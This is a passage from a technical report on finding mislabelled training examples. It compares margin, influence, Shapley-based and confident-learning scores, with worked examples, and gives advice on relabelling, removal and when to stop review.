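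These times are for explaining individual predictions. Ranking by influence on validation loss needs only one such calculation. Self-influence for 50,000 training images would take five months at 267 seconds each, but this is an overestimate because each measured time also includes comparing the test image with the whole training set. The 7-second fit is less useful for finding wrong labels because it is trained to reproduce an existing model's outputs instead of the recorded labels.

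Jia, Wu and colleagues timed Shapley approximations and leave-one-out for a ResNet-18 on up to about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With features from a pretrained network, KNN-Shapley was several orders of magnitude faster than TMC-Shapley, G-Shapley and leave-one-out on the larger samples, though the paper gives the times only in a chart. TMC-Shapley and G-Shapley could handle about 1,000 examples with logistic regression or a shallow network, but did not finish in a reasonable time for larger datasets and deep networks.

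Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed 1,000 values on tabular, text and image data. KNN-Shapley was the fastest, and Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were slow. Most of the other methods took similar amounts of time because each trained 1,000 models.

Some nearest-neighbour values take longer to compute. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) gives closer neighbours more weight, which adds computing time. The unweighted version took only a few seconds in the same setting. Using the predicted class as the utility also adds computation. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, computing exact hard-label Shapley values for one test point and 10,000 training points did not finish within 10 hours. The paper's new algorithm for unweighted hard-label Banzhaf values handled a million training points,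 but soft-label KNN-Shapley scaled even better.

### Choosing a score

Training loss should come first, since it needs only predictions. If one saves the predictions during every epoch, a stronger version costs no extra training. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, the most reliable score averaged each example's class probabilities over all epochs and then took the logit margin:

margin = log(highest average probability of any other class) − log(average probability of the recorded class).

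Suppose two photographs labelled "cat" both have an average probability of 0.3 for cat. The first has 0.6 for dog, and the second has 0.1 for each of seven other classes. Their losses, computed from these averages, are equal. Their margins are 0.69 and −1.10, so the margin ranks the first photograph as more suspicious, which makes sense because the model gives dog a higher probability than cat.

A more expensive score has to earn its place in a test on the user's own data:

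1. Verify some randomly chosen labels, then change 200 of the correct ones, preferably to classes that people might confuse with the true one.
2. Retrain the model and rank the whole training set by loss, by margin and by the additional score.
3. Count the planted labels that each ranking finds within the number of examples the reviewer can check.
4. Keep the additional score only if it clearly finds more.

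All the rankings are tested on the same 200 labels, so comparing two of them depends only on the labels that one finds and the other misses. Suppose the new score finds 30 that the loss ranking misses, and misses 20 that the loss ranking finds. The new score leads by 10, but the standard error is about √50 ≈ 7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test cannot measure precision, because the unverified labels contain unknown errors.

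The model type determines which scores are worth testing. Self-influence is worth testing for logistic regression and other small convex models, because a single factorisation of the Hessian can be reused for every example. For a deep network, scores from earlier checkpoints are better candidates than self-influence at the end of training. BoostIn suits boosted trees if trusted validation labels are available. Representer weights are hardly worth testing for a softmax classifier, since they rank examples in the same order as the loss.

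If trusted validation labels are available, KNN-Shapley on pretrained features is the next method to try, followed by influence on validation loss. Data Shapley itself is practical for about 1,000 examples and a model that trains in seconds. It may also suit a model without usable gradients.

Improving the model may help more than changing the score. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) finds that detection depends heavily on the underlying model, and recommends calibrating it so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

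### When confident learning is the better tool

Unlike the three methods in this report, confident learning directly estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) introduced the method. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that it needs only the recorded labels and each example's class probabilities from a model that was not trained on that example. Five-fold cross-validation provides these probabilities for the whole dataset.

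The method first sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class among examples labelled with it. It then assigns each example to the most probable class whose threshold it reaches, if any. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.6 for dog. A photograph labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.35 for cat and 0.65 for dog counts as a likely dog. One labelled "dog" with 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog reaches neither threshold, so it does not count as an error, even though the model gives cat the higher probability. The thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about cats.

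The counts give an estimate of the number of errors. If a dataset has 1,000 examples labelled cat and the method assigns 760 of them to cat, 40 to dog and the rest to neither, it estimates that 40/800 = 5% of the 1,000, or 50 examples, are really dogs. One variant then flags the 50 examples with the lowest probability of being cats. Another flags the 50 whose probability of being dogs most exceeds their probability of being cats.

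Confident learning is the better choice when the aim is to correct the dataset, when the user needs to know which classes get confused, or when only predictions are available. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, but it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues explain that it can fail on an individual example when the probability for the true class falls below its threshold, or when the probability for another class reaches that class's threshold.

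The resulting underestimate can be large. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed 40,000 test pages from a collection of scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. Confident learning, using probabilities from eleven models, gave estimates of 2.0% to 6.0%. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label found 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels, with a precision of 38.3% to 53.3%. If the training labels contain the same mistakes, the models may have learned to repeat them, which would explain the low estimates.

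Confident learning is not always the best detector, even when its assumptions hold. Pickler and colleagues found the averaged logit margin more reliable overall, with predictions from a single training run. They also found no reason to prefer held-out predictions for most methods other than confident learning.

### Finding wrong labels and improving the model

A reviewer who finds the most wrong labels does not necessarily improve the model the most. The soft-label and hard-label utilities in the nearest-neighbour Banzhaf study illustrate the difference. Suppose four of a validation example's five nearest neighbours have the correct label and one has a flipped label. Correcting the flip raises the soft-label utility, the share of matching neighbours, from 0.8 to 1, but the hard-label utility stays at 1 because the majority was already right. If only two of the five match, correcting one flipped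 label raises the soft-label utility by the same 0.2 and also changes the prediction from wrong to right.

Averaged over the twelve datasets in the study's table of recovery rates, soft-label KNN-Shapley recovered 50% of the flipped labels, hard-label Banzhaf values 26%, leave-one-out 15% and a random order 8%. Judging by the individual rates, each run had only about 11 flipped labels, so the gap on any one dataset is uncertain, but the average gap is too large to be chance.

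The study recommends soft-label values for finding errors and hard-label values for improving performance, since reversing labels in hard-label order raised accuracy more. The second recommendation fits a project where only one classifier matters. If other people will use the dataset, an error that doesn't change this classifier's predictions may still affect a different model. Some examples with low hard-label values also had correct labels. Reversing those labels adds errors to the dataset even if accuracy rises, so a person still has to check each example before changing its label.

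A similar problem arises when one deletes the lowest-valued examples and trains on the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that, for arbitrary utilities, Shapley values alone can be no better than guessing at predicting which of two subsets trains the better model. They give an example with three data owners:

| Data used | First case | Second case |
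|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 2 only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owners 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Owners 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Owners 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so you can't tell from the values how dropping an owner would affect the utility. In the second case, owners 1 and 2 have the same data, so dropping either one leaves the utility unchanged, while dropping owner 3 reduces it to 2/3.

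Wrong labels are a more favourable case for Data Shapley. If replacing a mislabelled example with a correctly labelled one never lowers the utility of any subset, then it is optimal to keep as many of the highest-valued examples as there are correctly labelled ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression. Selecting the highest-valued examples did about as well as random selection on clean data, but with many flipped labels it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. The test used the same validation set to compute the values and judge the result, which favours Data Shapley. The results still suggest that deleting low-valued examples makes sense while most of them are mislabelled, and that the ranking is a poor guide to further deletions.

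*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a remedy called NASH. It keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation example v instead of averaging them, and chooses the training subset M that maximises

Σᵥ −exp(−λ · sᵥ(M)),

where sᵥ(M) is the sum of the values in M for v, and λ sets how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the chosen data already have a sum of 1 for one validation example and 0 for another, with λ = 1. A training example that adds 0.2 for the first raises the objective by 0.07, while one that adds 0.2 for the second raises it by 0.18. Their ordinary Data Shapley values could be identical.

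NASH needs no further training runs. Once the values were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples with 5,000 validation examples took 53 seconds. In the paper's tests, including those on text data with flipped labels, NASH led to higher accuracy than plain Data Shapley. However, these tests measure the quality of the selected training set, so they do not show that NASH finds more wrong labels.

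### Relabelling, removing or downweighting

What to do with a flagged example depends on how likely its label is to be wrong. In the four-point example, the fit with all labels correct is θ = 0.3. The table shows the fit after each action on the point at 2, depending on whether its label was wrong.

| Action | θ if the label was wrong | θ if the label was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0.1 | 0.3 |
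| Halve its weight | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| Remove it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reverse the label without checking | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Checking the label first gives 0.3 whether or not the flag is right. Without a check, removing the point comes closer to 0.3 on average than leaving it alone if more than 25% of flagged labels are wrong. Reversing the label does better than removing the point only if more than 75% are wrong. Other datasets have different thresholds. Halving the point's weight does less harm than removing it when the flag is mistaken, but leaves more of the damage from the wrong label when the flag is right.

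Removing flagged examples does little harm where many similar examples remain. George and colleagues warn that it can also delete correctly labelled examples from sparse regions, making the model worse there. One alternative is to discard only the suspicious label and keep the input for semi-supervised learning, which preserves the distribution of inputs. Another is to give the learning algorithm both a trusted and an untrusted set, so that it can reweight or relabel untrusted examples individually. This uses more of the label information but depends heavily on the trusted set, where any remaining errors can do a lot of damage.

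Removing flagged examples has had mixed results. Northcutt and Jiang reported moderate accuracy gains on ImageNet after cleaning. Mercier and colleagues found that deleting suspected examples worked no better than keeping them. *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets* (2021) tested a method that moves some examples into an invented class, so that their labels are wrong by definition, and uses their margins to set a cut-off. Removing examples beyond that cut-off brought no major improvement on text data, and the paper proposes correcting the labels instead. Having a person relabel flagged examples is therefore the safest default, with removal for inputs that fit none of the classes.

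### When to stop inspecting

The share of wrong labels in the latest batch is the simplest guide to when to stop checking. At 30 seconds per check, finding each error takes one minute when half the batch is wrong and 25 minutes when 2% is. The ranking no longer helps once the latest batch has no higher share of errors than a random sample of the remaining examples.

Reviewers' own mistakes also limit how many examples are worth checking. Suppose a share p of a batch is mislabelled, and a reviewer gives the wrong answer for a share e of examples, whether or not the recorded label is correct. Checking the batch changes its error rate from p to e, so it helps only if p is greater than e. With e = 3%, a reviewer who checks 1,000 examples containing 20 wrong labels would leave about 30. If a second person has to confirm every proposed change, fewer correct labels are changed by mistake, so more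 examples are worth checking.

Checking a random sample of the uninspected examples gives an estimate of how many errors remain. If 100 checks find no errors, the remaining error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Among 90,000 uninspected examples, that would be up to 2,700 errors. If 1,000 checks find none, the limit falls to 0.3%, or about 270 errors. Sampling is safer than stopping at the number of errors that confident learning predicts, which in the document audit would have left at least half the wrong labels in place.

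If the goal is a better model, one can retrain after each batch of corrections and measure accuracy on trusted examples that were not used for the ranking. A single batch without improvement is weak evidence for stopping, because correcting a wrong label often doesn't change any predictions.
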